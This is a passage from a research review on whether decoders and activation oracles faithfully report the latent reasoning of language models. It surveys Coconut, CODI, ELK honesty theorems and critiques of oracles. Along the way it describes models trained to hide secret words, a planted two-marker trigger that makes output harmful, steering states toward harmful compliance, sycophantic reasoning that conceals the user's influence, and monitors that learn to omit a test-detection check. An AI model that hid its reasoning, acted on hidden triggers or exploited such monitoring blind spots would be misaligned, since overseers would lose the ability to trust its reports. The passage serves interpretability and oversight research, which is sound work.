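| Control without feedback | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut with mixed training stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

Being able to decode a number from a latent thought is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it. But Coconut's arithmetic collapses without its latent thoughts, and CODI's gets much worse. Together with the decoding results, this suggests that the latent thoughts of these small models usually hold the intermediate results of a sensible solution, and that the models use them. There is less evidence about which operations connect the results. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the latent thoughts may match sensible solutions well because the models were trained on reference traces, and that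 the match may not extend to latent reasoning models with weaker ties to written language.

Oddly, the model in the last row of the table does better at arithmetic with its thoughts removed. It learned from a schedule that sometimes mixed in examples from other stages. When Aswal and colleagues ran it on a different question but restored the thoughts from the original one, the output moved back towards the original answer more than when they restored any other part of the input. So the thoughts strongly influence the answer, and on balance they make it worse. A reference trace always ends in the right answer, so it would presumably describe these thoughts poorly.

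### Logic puzzles: the right answer without the path

The match is much worse on logic puzzles. Dilgren and Wiegreffe ended the latent reasoning early by inserting its closing marker. On the ProsQA and PrOntoQA datasets, both kinds of latent reasoning model nearly always gave the same answer without any latent thoughts. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of it before their answers settled.

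Dilgren and Wiegreffe then trained models that could answer directly, after written reasoning, or after latent reasoning, so that all three modes shared the same training data. Coconut's latent mode did no better than direct answers on either set of puzzles, and CODI's was within 0.4 percentage points of direct answers. The advantage earlier work credited to latent thoughts seems to come from training on solutions. Hao and colleagues had interpreted Coconut's latent thoughts on ProsQA as a breadth-first search, but Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in their control model, which has no feedback loop to carry out such a search.

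*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* tests more directly whether a model follows the path in the reference trace. Each ProsQA puzzle offers two candidate answers, A and B. The researchers rewired a link in the graph for 405 of the 500 test puzzles so that the correct answer changed from A to B, and used a search algorithm to confirm the change. They then measured:

- Counterfactual responsiveness = Pr(answer to the edited puzzle is B, given that the answer to the original was A)

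A model that follows the path should respond to the change. Over ten epochs (passes through the training data), Coconut's accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6% while its responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. At the checkpoints with the best validation scores, responsiveness was about 17% for Coconut and 4% for CODI, compared with 73% for a model that wrote out its reasoning. The edits alone don't seem to explain Coconut's errors. Late in training, it was right on 97% of puzzles after edits that left the answer unchanged, and on 21% of the same puzzles after edits that changed it.

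Suppose developers used the reference paths from ProsQA to train a reporter on this model. Every label would describe a valid route to the correct answer, and the model would usually have printed that answer. But in most cases it would have printed the same answer if someone had broken the route. The labels would then be wrong about the reasoning throughout the training set, whereas in the 48 × 25 example they were wrong only outside it. (This is not quite proof, because the edited puzzles may look unlike anything the model saw in training.)

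Responsiveness fell when the training schedule replaced another written step with a latent thought, and it fell most for puzzles that had just lost their last written step. When the researchers postponed one of these replacements by six epochs, the fall came six epochs later. In this case, the procedure meant to put the reference trace into the latent thoughts also stopped the model from following it. Training each latent thought to predict the concept that the replaced step had reached raised final responsiveness from 10% to 30%.

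### Why the studies disagree

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, concluded that Coconut's latent thoughts are uninterpretable placeholders. They swapped latent thoughts between questions in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy barely moved, from 60.9% to 61.0%, although 17.9% of the answers changed. When they swapped written reasoning instead, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4%, and 52.8% of the answers changed.

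Zhang and colleagues also shifted the models' internal states to try to make them comply with harmful requests. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, shifting the states of the written reasoning worked half the time, and shifting the latent thoughts worked 5% of the time. In a Qwen model, the rates were 11.9% and 9.6%, respectively.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe, by contrast, conclude that current latent reasoning models largely encode interpretable processes. Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of task. Zhang and colleagues taught their models to use latent thoughts on PrOntoQA, one of the datasets where the thoughts were unnecessary, and ran the exchange on multiple-choice questions. A model can often choose between printed options just from reading the question, but it can't so easily produce a number that appears nowhere in the text.

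*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* uses the same GSM8K problems in two formats. When a Coconut model had to produce the answer itself, replacing its latent thoughts with noise changed more of its answers as training went on. When another Coconut model had to pick one of two options, the same replacement changed fewer answers as training went on. The two models were trained separately, and the second also saw wrong options, so format may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, any description of what Coconut's latent thoughts do seems to need to name the task.

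The studies also measure different things. The decoding results show that a number is present, while the exchange shows whether the answer changes when the latent thoughts come from another question. Both findings can be correct, even about one model. For someone who wants to train a reporter, a reference trace is a fairly good label for small models that correctly solve open-ended arithmetic problems, but a bad one for models solving logic puzzles. Nobody has shown how good a label it is for a large model on the tasks people worry about.

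### Models with planted reasoning

Developers who don't know how an ordinary model reasons can try to build one whose reasoning they do know. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) trained a small Coconut model on stories about social situations, some with one or both of two special markers in the prompt. When only the first marker was present, the training solutions included reasoning about harmful options, but the final output stayed harmless. When both were present, the output usually became harmful too. Ramjee calls the model "armed" if adding the second marker would make the output harmful, so researchers can assign the label without interpreting the model's latent thoughts.

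This label is correct by definition, but it describes what the model would do. It doesn't establish whether the latent thoughts run through the harmful options in the training solutions. The model learned through a schedule like Coconut's, and the ProsQA results show that training on a solution doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. The model could produce the same behaviour by following a much simpler rule of giving harmful output when both markers are present.

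A reporter that only checks the prompt for the first marker would fit these labels perfectly. Hiding the prompt might not help, because traces of the marker may remain in the latent thoughts. Ramjee anticipated part of this problem, and trained a simple classifier only on prompts with the second marker, then tested it on prompts without it. The classifier identified armed cases with 89% accuracy from the first latent thought and 58% from the sixth.

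Ramjee interprets the results as the model planning something harmful and then suppressing it. But in both sets, the armed cases contained the first marker and the others did not, so a classifier that detected a fading trace of that marker could give the same results, including the decline. The experiment shows that something in the latent thoughts distinguishes cases with identical-looking outputs, which is useful for monitoring, but it doesn't provide labels for a reporter that has to describe the reasoning.

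### Measuring what a latent thought does

Labels from experiments don't depend on how anyone thinks the problem should be solved, so the human simulator loses its main advantage. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* sets one latent thought at a time to zero and counts how often the final answer changes. On GSM8K, the answer changes in roughly 10% to 20% of cases or more for several models, and on commonsense questions mostly in fewer than 10%. Models built on stronger base models change their answers less often.

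The same study traces how a change to one step affects later ones. In written reasoning, a step mainly affects the next step. In latent reasoning, the effect often skips steps, sometimes going straight to the last latent thought. A report that presents the latent thoughts as a chain, with each result feeding the next, may therefore misdescribe how the steps depend on each other even if every number in it is right.

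Developers learn from such an experiment only whether replacing one state with another changed the answer. The result can depend heavily on the replacement. For the Llama version of CODI on ProsQA, *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* reports that replacing all the latent thoughts with zeros changed 36.9% of answers at the end of training. Replacing them with average values changed 0.4%, and noise of a similar size changed 1.4%. A developer could therefore label the same thoughts important or irrelevant depending on the replacement used. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous because, as Aswal and colleagues point out, the model may have a second route to the answer that takes over when the first one fails.

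Here too, a reporter can score well without looking at the latent thoughts. Suppose it has to answer "Did the result depend on the third latent thought?", and removing that thought changes the model's answer in 15% of cases. A reporter that always replies "no" scores 85%. One that learns for which kinds of question the model's answer tends to change will do better, and it can learn this from the questions alone.

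A more targeted experiment would tell developers more. Suppose they suspect that a reasoner computes 48 × 25 as 12 × 100. They could replace its internal representation of 12 with a representation of 13 taken from another case. If the answer changed to 1300, they would have good evidence that the reasoner multiplies that value by 100. But to run this experiment, they would already have to suspect that the reasoner uses 12 and know where it represents that number.

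### Honest answers and evaluators who make mistakes

Researchers can always hope for better labels. Friedl and colleagues prove two theorems about how far better labels would help, starting from their definition of honesty. In symbols, let Y be the variable that a question asks about, o what the agent observes, and P_A the probabilities in the agent's own model of the world. Then the answer y is honest if, for every possible value y′:

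- P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | o)

One of their examples is a football referee who wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes. He ignores their correct report and disallows a good goal. His decision is honest because it follows from what he believes, but it isn't truthful.

They represent training as a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with extra nodes for the agent's decisions and its reward. An evaluator makes its best guess E at the answer, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer D equals E and 0 otherwise. An agent is "robustly capable" on a set of situations if it earns the highest possible expected reward in each.

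Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make learnable mistakes. These are mistakes that the agent could predict from what it observes, so that in some training situation the most probable label differs from the most probable truth:

- The y with the highest P(E = y | o) ≠ the y with the highest P(Y = y | o)

The theorem states that every robustly capable agent is then an evaluation simulator. Because the agent is rewarded for matching the evaluator, it can earn the highest possible reward only by giving the evaluator's wrong answer in that situation. By an earlier theorem of Richens and Everitt, an agent this capable must also have an accurate model of the world, so it doesn't believe the answer it gives, which makes the answer dishonest.

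In the multiplication example, a few labeling mistakes are enough for the human simulator to outscore the direct translator. Suppose the 1,000 training numbers include 40 multiples of 4, for which the reasoner divides. The developers don't know this and label all 1,000 cases with the usual split into tens and units. The direct translator correctly reports the division in those 40 cases but is marked wrong each time, so it scores 96% while the human simulator scores 100%.

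A difference of four percentage points matters because the usual loss heavily penalises confident answers that contradict the labels. If each report is a choice between "split" and "divided", and both reporters give 99% probability to the answer they favour, the simulator's average loss is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. The translator's is 0.96 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 4.6, or about 0.19, because −ln 0.01 is about 4.6. The translator's loss is therefore about 19 times as large, and gradient descent will push it to change its answers.

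These mistakes are learnable because the number 48 is enough to predict the label "split". Random mistakes are less harmful. If a labeller had spoiled 40 labels at random, the true method would still be the best guess at the label for every number, and a reporter could score better than the translator only by memorising the individual errors. Labels taken from reference traces contain systematic errors because they describe the standard method even when the reasoner uses another one.

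### Correct labels are not enough

Now suppose someone discovers the exception and corrects the 40 labels. The translator scores 100%, and a reporter that always describes the split drops to 96%. But another reporter also scores 100%, without using the latent thoughts. It has learned to describe a division if the number in the prompt is a multiple of 4, and a split if it isn't.

| Reporter | Score with 40 wrong labels | Score with 40 corrected labels | Report if the reasoner divides 50 by mistake |
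|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 96% | 100% | Divided |
| Always describes the split | 100% | 96% | Split |
| Applies the multiple-of-4 rule to the prompt | 96% | 100% | Split |

The reasoner usually follows the rule, so this reporter will often be right on new numbers too. The reporter fails when the reasoner departs from the rule, for instance by mistaking 50 for a multiple of 4 and answering 1200. People would most want an accurate report in cases like this. Planting the exception deliberately would lead to the same problem, because the developers would need some feature of the prompt to trigger it, and a reporter could learn to look for that feature.

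Theorem 5.2 generalises this. When the evaluator's mistakes all lie outside training, a training method that is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in the training situations may still produce the evaluation simulator. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare an agent that aims to give the true answer with one that aims to match the evaluator. Both aims lead to the same answers until the evaluator's first mistake. In the example, the developers who corrected the labels now believe in the multiple-of-4 rule and would say "split" for 50.

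Theorem 5.1 uses Richens and Everitt's result, so it holds for "almost all" environments with one decision and one reward, in which the best policy depends on the circumstances and the agent's answer affects only its reward. Theorem 5.2 requires neither that result nor those conditions. Both theorems require each question to refer unambiguously to one of the variables that the developers and the agent share.

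### Whether the theorems apply to reasoning

They do in the multiplication example, where the variable Y is the reasoner's method, its possible values are "split" and "divided", and the label is the developers' best guess at which method the reasoner used. The same should hold for any question about reasoning that developers can pose as multiple choice.

The theorems are harder to apply to the question "How did you get that answer?" Developers could break it into smaller questions, such as whether 12 appeared in the latent thoughts and whether replacing it with 13 would have changed the answer. The second question is about cause and effect, which Friedl and colleagues leave out, but developers can turn it into a variable with a measured value by running an experiment. The theorems would then apply to reports about the result of that experiment. They don't cover steps for which the developers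 have no variable, and for those steps it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

Theorem 5.1 also describes an agent far more capable than any existing reporter. That agent adapts perfectly to every change in circumstances, so it must know that the reasoner divided. A real reporter may not know this, so its false answer need not be dishonest, but training on the labels still pushes it towards that answer. Developers who care only whether a report is true, not whether anyone is to blame for it, need only the first half of the theorem.

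Sharing weights between the reporter and the reasoner makes a bigger difference. Friedl and colleagues assume that the environment stays fixed while training changes the agent. This assumption fits a separate decoder, which can't alter the latent thoughts it describes. But in a design like Zhao and colleagues', where one network does both jobs, training on the wrong labels might make them true by causing the network to split multiples of 4. The report scores wouldn't show whether this had happened.

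Finally, Theorem 5.2 gives no probability that training will produce the simulator. Friedl and colleagues use "indifferent" to mean that, as far as the developers know, the algorithm could output either agent, so the theorem wouldn't apply to developers who knew that gradient descent favoured translators. But developers couldn't learn this from training scores, which are identical for both agents. They would have to test reporters on cases where the prompt and the latent thoughts point to different methods.

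## What reporters trained on labelled activations have learned

Most reporters tested so far read the activations of ordinary language models, which do their longer reasoning in text. The results are still relevant to latent reasoning, because these reporters also learn from labelled answers. Some recover information that the text never contained, but others get scores they could have got from the text alone.

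### How an activation oracle works

In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt defined a task they named LatentQA, in which a language model receives another model's activations (its hidden states at some layer) and answers questions about them. They trained their decoder on questions about a model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives it. In *Activation Oracles* (December 2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained decoders on a wider mixture of tasks because they wanted a general-purpose reporter that could handle questions unlike any in its training data.

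An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will report on, which Karvonen and colleagues call the target. Suppose the target reads a film review. The researchers record its hidden states v₁, …, v_K at K positions in one layer. They then write a prompt for the oracle that gives the number of that layer, K placeholder tokens, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Near the bottom of the oracle's stack, they add one recorded state at each placeholder:

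- hᵢ′ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

Here hᵢ is the oracle's own state at placeholder i, and ‖hᵢ‖ is the length of that vector. The formula rescales vᵢ to the same length, so states from any layer have a comparable size when they reach the oracle. This discards the original length of vᵢ, so the oracle can't use anything the target encoded in that length. The oracle then writes its answer, and training adjusts a small set of added weights to make the labelled answer more probable. For a target with eight billion parameters, training takes about ten hours on one high-end GPU.

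The training set has about a million examples:

- **System prompts.** The target has instructions to behave in some way, for instance like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about them. A model that can read the instructions writes the labels.
- **Yes-or-no questions.** These come from seven existing datasets and cover things like whether a review is positive or a statement is true.
- **Context prediction.** The oracle receives states from up to 20 consecutive tokens and has to produce the tokens that came before or after them. This makes up about 60% of the mixture, because any text can supply examples.

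These labels all describe the instructions the target received or the passage it was reading, not a computation. Even the label for "Is this statement true?" depends on whether the statement is true, not on whether the target took it to be true. An oracle could therefore fit the whole training set by reconstructing the text from the states and answering as any competent reader would.

Karvonen and colleagues designed their tests to catch an oracle that does only this. One test used 20 versions of a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model that other researchers had trained to play Taboo, a game in which the model hints at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle had been trained only on states from the original Gemma model. Given states from the altered versions, it identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examines the model's internals.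 In another test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model follows an encoded instruction that it will not reveal. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that examines the model's internals, but prompting the Llama model in the right way worked better than both.

The oracle also received the difference between a model's states before and after training on bad advice. It scored 2 out of 5 on average, where 2 means identifying the subject of the training, such as risky investments. An existing tool that needs tuning for each task scored the same. An oracle was the best method or tied for best on three of the four tests Karvonen and colleagues ran.

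The oracle names the secret word correctly one time in five, which is a poor record for a safety tool. But it can't be copying the word from the conversation, because the word isn't there, and it wasn't trained on any model with a secret. Some of what it learned from a million questions about text therefore carries over to information that exists only in the target model.

### Answers without activations

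Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether the earlier decoders needed the activations. They used questions from previous work on these decoders, such as which currency a country uses. A LatentQA decoder built from Llama answered 64% correctly from activations, averaged over six sets of questions. An ordinary copy of Llama, given the original text and the same questions, also got 64%. With a different model, Ministral, the text-only copy got 68% and the decoder got 61%.

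The decoder couldn't see the text, so it must have got the subject of the question from the activations, even though the scores were equal. Li and colleagues suspected that it was recovering the text from the activations and then answering from that. To see whether this was possible, they trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from one layer's activations, and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. Llama averaged 64% this way, while the decoder averaged 61% reading the same layer. So we can't tell from these questions whether a decoder is reporting what the target knows or recovering the text and answering the question itself.

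The next experiment separates the two by giving the target facts that the decoder doesn't have. Li and colleagues invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game, and trained a target on their biographies. They made one dataset where the facts suit the names, one where they shuffled the facts among the people, and one where the names and the attributes are all made up. These are the average scores over the six attributes:

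| | Facts suit the names | Facts shuffled | Everything made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA decoder with the target's activations | 33% | 4% | 0% |
| Untrained Llama with the text only | 15% | 1% | 0% |

The decoder appears to recover a name from the activations and then work out the answer itself from what it already associates with such names. When it read the activations of a target that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, even though that target had never learned the originals.

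Li and colleagues considered whether the activations simply lacked the information. They created a version of the made-up dataset with fewer possible answers and used it to train a linear probe, a very simple classifier with no knowledge of its own. The probe got 25% right, compared with 10% for guessing. The decoder still scored zero, even after they had trained it on made-up biographies of the same kind. The activations therefore contained at least some of the information, but the decoder didn't report it.

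Karvonen and colleagues took up this challenge with activation oracles. They rebuilt the shuffled dataset, since the original wasn't public, and gave the target only the sentence "My name is" with a name filled in. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. An oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. Stereotypes can't explain these scores because the facts were shuffled, so the wider training seems to have taught the oracles to read some information from the activations. It is hard to say how much of the available information the oracles recovered. The targets answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions, which suggests that they didn't represent the facts very robustly.

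### Nearby text and the oracle's own knowledge

The main critique of activation oracles is *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), which tests the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues released for Qwen3 models. It attributes many of their apparent successes to "text inversion", where the oracle decodes the words near the activation and paraphrases them. An oracle can also answer from its own weights, as the LatentQA decoder did with the invented people. On the three tasks the critique describes where text inversion can't help, the oracles performed at or barely above chance.

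In one task, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target had begun writing it. It produced the same few numbers whatever the problem was. Any of the shortcut reporters would have done better, since a competent re-solver would at least have recovered the problem and worked it out.

In another task, on sycophancy, the target changed its answer to suit the user's stated preference and justified the new answer in its written reasoning without mentioning the user. The oracle couldn't reliably tell such reasoning from reasoning where the user had expressed no preference.

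In the remaining task, the target worked on a puzzle that lacked necessary information. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, the blog version of the critique, compares the oracle's verdicts on short stretches of text that occur word for word both when the puzzle is complete and when something is missing. The target's states differ between the two cases, but the oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 pairs. This is how a human simulator would behave, since somebody reading only those words couldn't tell the cases apart either.

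The oracles did better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The researchers tested how they did this by editing the earlier reasoning so that the model would turn back for a different reason. The oracles' correct answers mostly repeated keywords near the point being probed, which again fits the human simulator. On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracles answered mostly from their own knowledge, so they were acting as re-solvers. However, they showed some ability to read states in tasks closer to their training. For example, they could detect that researchers had slightly shifted the target's states before this showed in the text, and could often pick the reason for a change of direction from a list.

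Anthropic, several of whose researchers worked on activation oracles, had warned of a similar problem in its post about them. A target might detect several clues that a user is Irish without inferring that the user is Irish. An oracle is a capable language model, so it might make that inference itself and report a belief that the target never formed. A linear probe is less likely to do this because it can't do much reasoning. The risk would be serious for latent reasoning, where the question is which conclusions the reasoner drew and how.

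Bauer and colleagues have since tried to fix the training. The group includes Karvonen as well as Neel Nanda, who co-authored the critique. They blame the LatentQA dataset for much of the vagueness. Its questions are about details of a complicated prompt that are often hard to recover from the activations, so the oracle learns to guess.

Their replacement dataset is built from the target's own chain of thought. Another language model splits the chain into a beginning and an end, and writes a question about the end. The question is meant to be one that can't be answered from the text of the beginning but might be answerable from the target's states at that point. The oracle receives only those states. On a new set of tests, where 0 is chance, the new dataset alone raised the oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.310. Adding other changes, such as reading five layers instead of one, raised it to 0.435.

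This kind of label is better for studying reasoning because it comes from what the target went on to do. But a re-solver can still fit many of the labels by recovering the problem and working out what a sensible model would do next. The method also needs a written continuation to supply the answer. Latent reasoning, where Bauer and colleagues expect oracles to be especially valuable, has no such text, so the developers would have to train on written reasoning and hope that the skill transferred.

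Bauer and colleagues also dispute the sycophancy result. Oracles built from Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything, so their accuracy is close to 50% even when they give "Yes" a higher probability in the right cases. The area under the curve measures this difference as the chance that an oracle gives "Yes" a higher probability on a random positive case than on a random negative one. On Bauer and colleagues' sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an area of 0.83, so accuracy can miss a real signal. But this doesn't fully answer the critique, because *Current activation oracles are hard to use* had already used the area under the curve and got only 0.60, on its own test with few examples.

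Bauer and colleagues have a stronger reply to the critique on backtracking. Given states from only the last token, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 for explaining why the target model was about to backtrack. With states from the last 50 tokens, it scored 2.10, better than the target model did when it could read the whole text. But they also find, in support of the critique, that oracles hallucinate often and that oracles trained further on narrow tasks never outperformed a simple linear probe.

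Repeated sampling helps with hallucinations. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues asked each question ten times and kept only the answers that at least eight samples agreed on. This filter kept 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of those answers were right, compared with 46.6% without it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence on the same kind of task. For free-text answers, agreement over 20 samples was the best guide.

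Checking whether an oracle's answers agree reveals when it is guessing, because guesses vary, but wouldn't reveal a shortcut reporter that consistently applies the wrong method. If asked how the reasoner multiplied 48 by 25, a human simulator would describe the split into tens and units every time, so developers would have high confidence in a false report.

### Learning to leave something out

If an oracle reads a model poorly, an obvious remedy is to train it on that model. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tried this with secret words and it made things worse. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". Then they trained a separate oracle on the states of each version, using the recipe of Karvonen and colleagues, and another on the original Qwen3-8B. For the versions that gave hints and had trained on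 nothing but the game, the oracles named the word this often:

| Oracle trained on | Exact word | Word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The top row is good evidence that an oracle can translate. Recovery from these models stayed strong when Bersia and Gaintseva had them write controlled text with little information in it. Hints in the text might otherwise reveal a word, but the controlled text would have given an oracle very few to use.

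The bottom row shows that an oracle trained on the model that hides "leaf" does badly on "leaf" but can often still name "moon". A linear probe can identify the word in the oracle's own internal states, so the word does reach the oracle, but it disappears in the later layers. On versions of the models that refused to discuss their secret, every oracle did worse and the gaps were smaller, but training on the right model still gave no reliable advantage.

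The training labels probably explain this, though Bersia and Gaintseva's results don't prove it. Every state this oracle received contained the secret, but the labels described prompts, reviews and passages of text. An oracle that mentioned leaves whenever it detected them would usually have been wrong, so training would teach it to treat the word as background and leave it out. This behaviour is closest to the human simulator, since the oracle has learned which answers its labellers would give and omits something they never mention. It doesn't match a re-solver or an answer reader.

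This result is worrying for reports about reasoning. Suppose a reasoner checks on every problem whether somebody is testing it. A reference trace for an arithmetic problem won't include that check, so a reporter trained on this reasoner would receive evidence of the check in every example and learn to omit it. More thorough training would make the reporter omit it more consistently.

### Reporters for latent thoughts

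Hardly anyone has trained a reporter on latent thoughts themselves. A post on iter.ca describes one attempt, but its author calls it "quick unpolished research notes", so the results are only suggestive. The reasoner was a CODI model with about a billion parameters. The reporter learned from three tasks: predicting how removing a latent thought would affect the answer, reading the final answer early, and recovering the question from the latent thoughts and the answer.

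The author describes the interpretations from this reporter, the answer reader that output "72" in the earlier example, as "mostly coherent but wrong". The latent thoughts weren't empty, because in a check in the notes similar to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's, the numbers and operations from the reference solution scored much higher than incorrect ones. The author explains that a better reporter is hard to train because labelling latent thoughts correctly would require somebody to have already solved the problem of interpreting them.

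*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, published in October 2026, gets round this difficulty by building the latent thoughts out of text. Its system has three parts:

1. An encoder compresses a written solution, reduced to its equations, into eight vectors of 512 numbers.
2. A decoder learns to write the equations back out, with nothing but the eight vectors as input.
3. The reasoner learns to produce such vectors itself. It starts from random noise and refines it over 20 steps with the question in view, and then answers from the question and the finished vectors.

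The developers know exactly which solution the encoder turned into each vector, so these vectors have correct labels. From them, the decoder reproduces about 99% of unseen solutions word for word. The thoughts that the reasoner generates itself are harder to decode. For these, the decoder recovers every reference result in the right order on about half the questions, compared with 38.5% for CODI and 19.1% for Coconut when their thoughts are read from the highest-scoring tokens. A model without latent thoughts scores 3.8% on the same test. Not all the failures are bad reports, because the test counts a valid solution by another route as a miss.

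To test whether the answer follows from the decoded steps, the researchers made pairs of questions that differ in one number. In one question, Ann is 9, her brother is twice her age, and the task is to find his age in three years. The steps are 9 × 2 = 18 and 18 + 3 = 21. In the second question, Ann is 8, so the steps are 8 × 2 = 16 and 16 + 3 = 19. The researchers ran the reasoner on the second question, saved its latent thought, and inserted it while the reasoner answered the first. An answer of 19 would mean that the reasoner had followed the inserted thought, and 21 would mean that it had worked from the question.

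Over 824 pairs, the final model followed the inserted thought 37% of the time. Many failures happened because the thought was already wrong. When the model could answer both questions correctly on its own, it followed the thought 76% of the time, compared with 68% for CODI, 19% for Coconut and nearly 100% for a model that writes its steps out. Its rate was 91% before a last stage of training that rewarded correct answers. That stage made the model more accurate but a little more reliant on the question.

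In pairs where the changed number alters an intermediate result, the new model's decoded thought showed the twin's values 81% of the time. In about 42% of pairs, it showed those values and the model also gave the twin's answer, compared with 16% for CODI and 6% for Coconut. When the new model gave the twin's answer, the decoded thought nearly always showed the values behind it. In most of the other cases, the thought went wrong after the intermediate result and the answer matched neither question. Some of those thoughts may have accurately reported mistaken reasoning, but this test doesn't count them.

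These are the best results so far for a reporter of latent thoughts, but the report and the model's answer can still disagree. If the reasoner refines its thought for only one step instead of 20, it answers 56.7% of questions correctly, while only 36.6% of the decoded solutions reach the right answer. So for at least a fifth of the questions, the model is right but the report describes a calculation that reaches a wrong answer. After 20 steps, the decoded solutions are right 62.6% of the time and the model 59.1%, so the report is sometimes right when the model is wrong.

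The decoder may be doing some of the reasoning itself. It has three billion parameters and the reasoner has one billion. The researchers found that a larger decoder gave better results, and suggest that it lets the encoder leave out details the decoder can fill in. They also note that the decoder can turn a slightly wrong vector into a well-formed solution. If the vectors contain 8, 2 and the instruction to multiply, a language model of that size can write 16 whether or not the reasoner computed it. The decoder could therefore be a re-solver that gets the problem from the latent thought. Changing Ann's age doesn't rule this out, because the change alters the 8 as well as the 16. A linear probe trained to find 16 in the vectors would help settle this, since a probe can't easily do the multiplication itself.

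### Two methods with the same answer

None of these experiments reproduces the 48 × 25 example. Doing so would require a reasoner with two methods, a reporter trained only on problems where the reasoner uses one of them, and a test on problems where the reasoner uses the other and still gets the right answer. Li and colleagues came closest to the first half of this setup by giving a target model facts that its decoder lacked, but they asked about facts, not steps. Bersia and Gaintseva knew what their models were hiding, but it was a single word.

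The twins in the flow-matching study have different numbers but the same method of solution. In both, for example, Ann's brother is twice her age. A reporter that always describes the standard solution with the right numbers filled in would therefore pass. The system could in principle allow a harder test, because its reasoner learned from several solutions to many of the questions and can produce different thoughts from different starting noise. Researchers could look for two thoughts that solve one question by different methods and check whether the decoder distinguishes them.

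They would then need another way to tell which route the reasoner took. In the twin test, the route can be inferred from the answer only because the two thoughts lead to different answers. When both routes end at 1200, replacing one thought with the other makes no visible difference. A targeted replacement, like swapping 12 for 13 in the earlier example, could show which route was taken.

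## What would make a report of latent reasoning true

An experiment can show that a reasoner used 12 on the way to 1200, but someone still has to decide which sentences about the reasoner that result makes true. Christiano and colleagues mostly avoid this difficulty by limiting themselves to straightforward questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room. They call this the "narrow" version of ELK. To show that a training method fails, a critic has to describe a case that passes a three-part test:

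1. The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
2. The model's answer is unambiguously wrong. This usually means that the question is about something concrete in the world, and that the case is a central example and not a borderline one.
3. The model knows that its answer is wrong. This is most likely when it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened.

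Swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with the real one is clearly robbery, but people could reasonably disagree about whether replacing the diamond's carbon atoms one by one over many years is robbery.

Whether a reasoner knows its own steps is a separate problem. The second condition is already difficult for reports of reasoning to meet, though some do. If a reasoner turns 48 into 12 and 12 into 1200, and does nothing else, "I added 1000 and 200" is as wrong as "the diamond is in the room" when the diamond has been stolen. But people can disagree about how to describe a hidden state in ordinary sentences, even though the only thing in dispute is which sentences its numbers make true, and not the numbers themselves.

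In the SmartVault, looking in the room helps settle which of two conflicting descriptions is true. Christiano and colleagues admit in a footnote that they can't specify precisely what function the direct translator should compute, or even say why one should exist. Their intuition is that one correspondence links the predictor's model to reality and another links reality to the human's model, so the translator should chain the two. With latent reasoning, the reality in the middle is the computation itself, so if two descriptions fit its states equally well, there is nothing separate to check them against.

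### Causal, representational and translational truth

Let x be the question, s the latent thoughts, and f(x, s) the answer the model gives with those latent thoughts in place. Write s[12→13] for the same latent thoughts after someone has replaced the representation of 12 with one of 13. A report that names a step could then be true in at least three senses:

- Causal: changing the named step would change the answer in the way the report implies. "It multiplied 12 by 100" requires f(x, s[12→13]) = 1300.
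- Representational: someone can decode the named content from the states. "It had the value 12" requires a decoder g with g(s) = 12.
- Translational: the report is the best rendering of the computation in human concepts. No other description that people could understand would fit better.

The first two have counterparts in philosophical theories of what gives a mental state its content, which Chalmers (2025) applies to AI systems in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Information theories define content by what a state correlates with, so a unit that usually fires in response to cats represents cats. Use theories define it by the state's effects, such as whether amplifying the state makes the system talk about cats. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither kind is complete. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition,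 which suggests that decoding alone may not be enough to identify arithmetic steps. Use works better for abstract concepts but often leaves several interpretations open.

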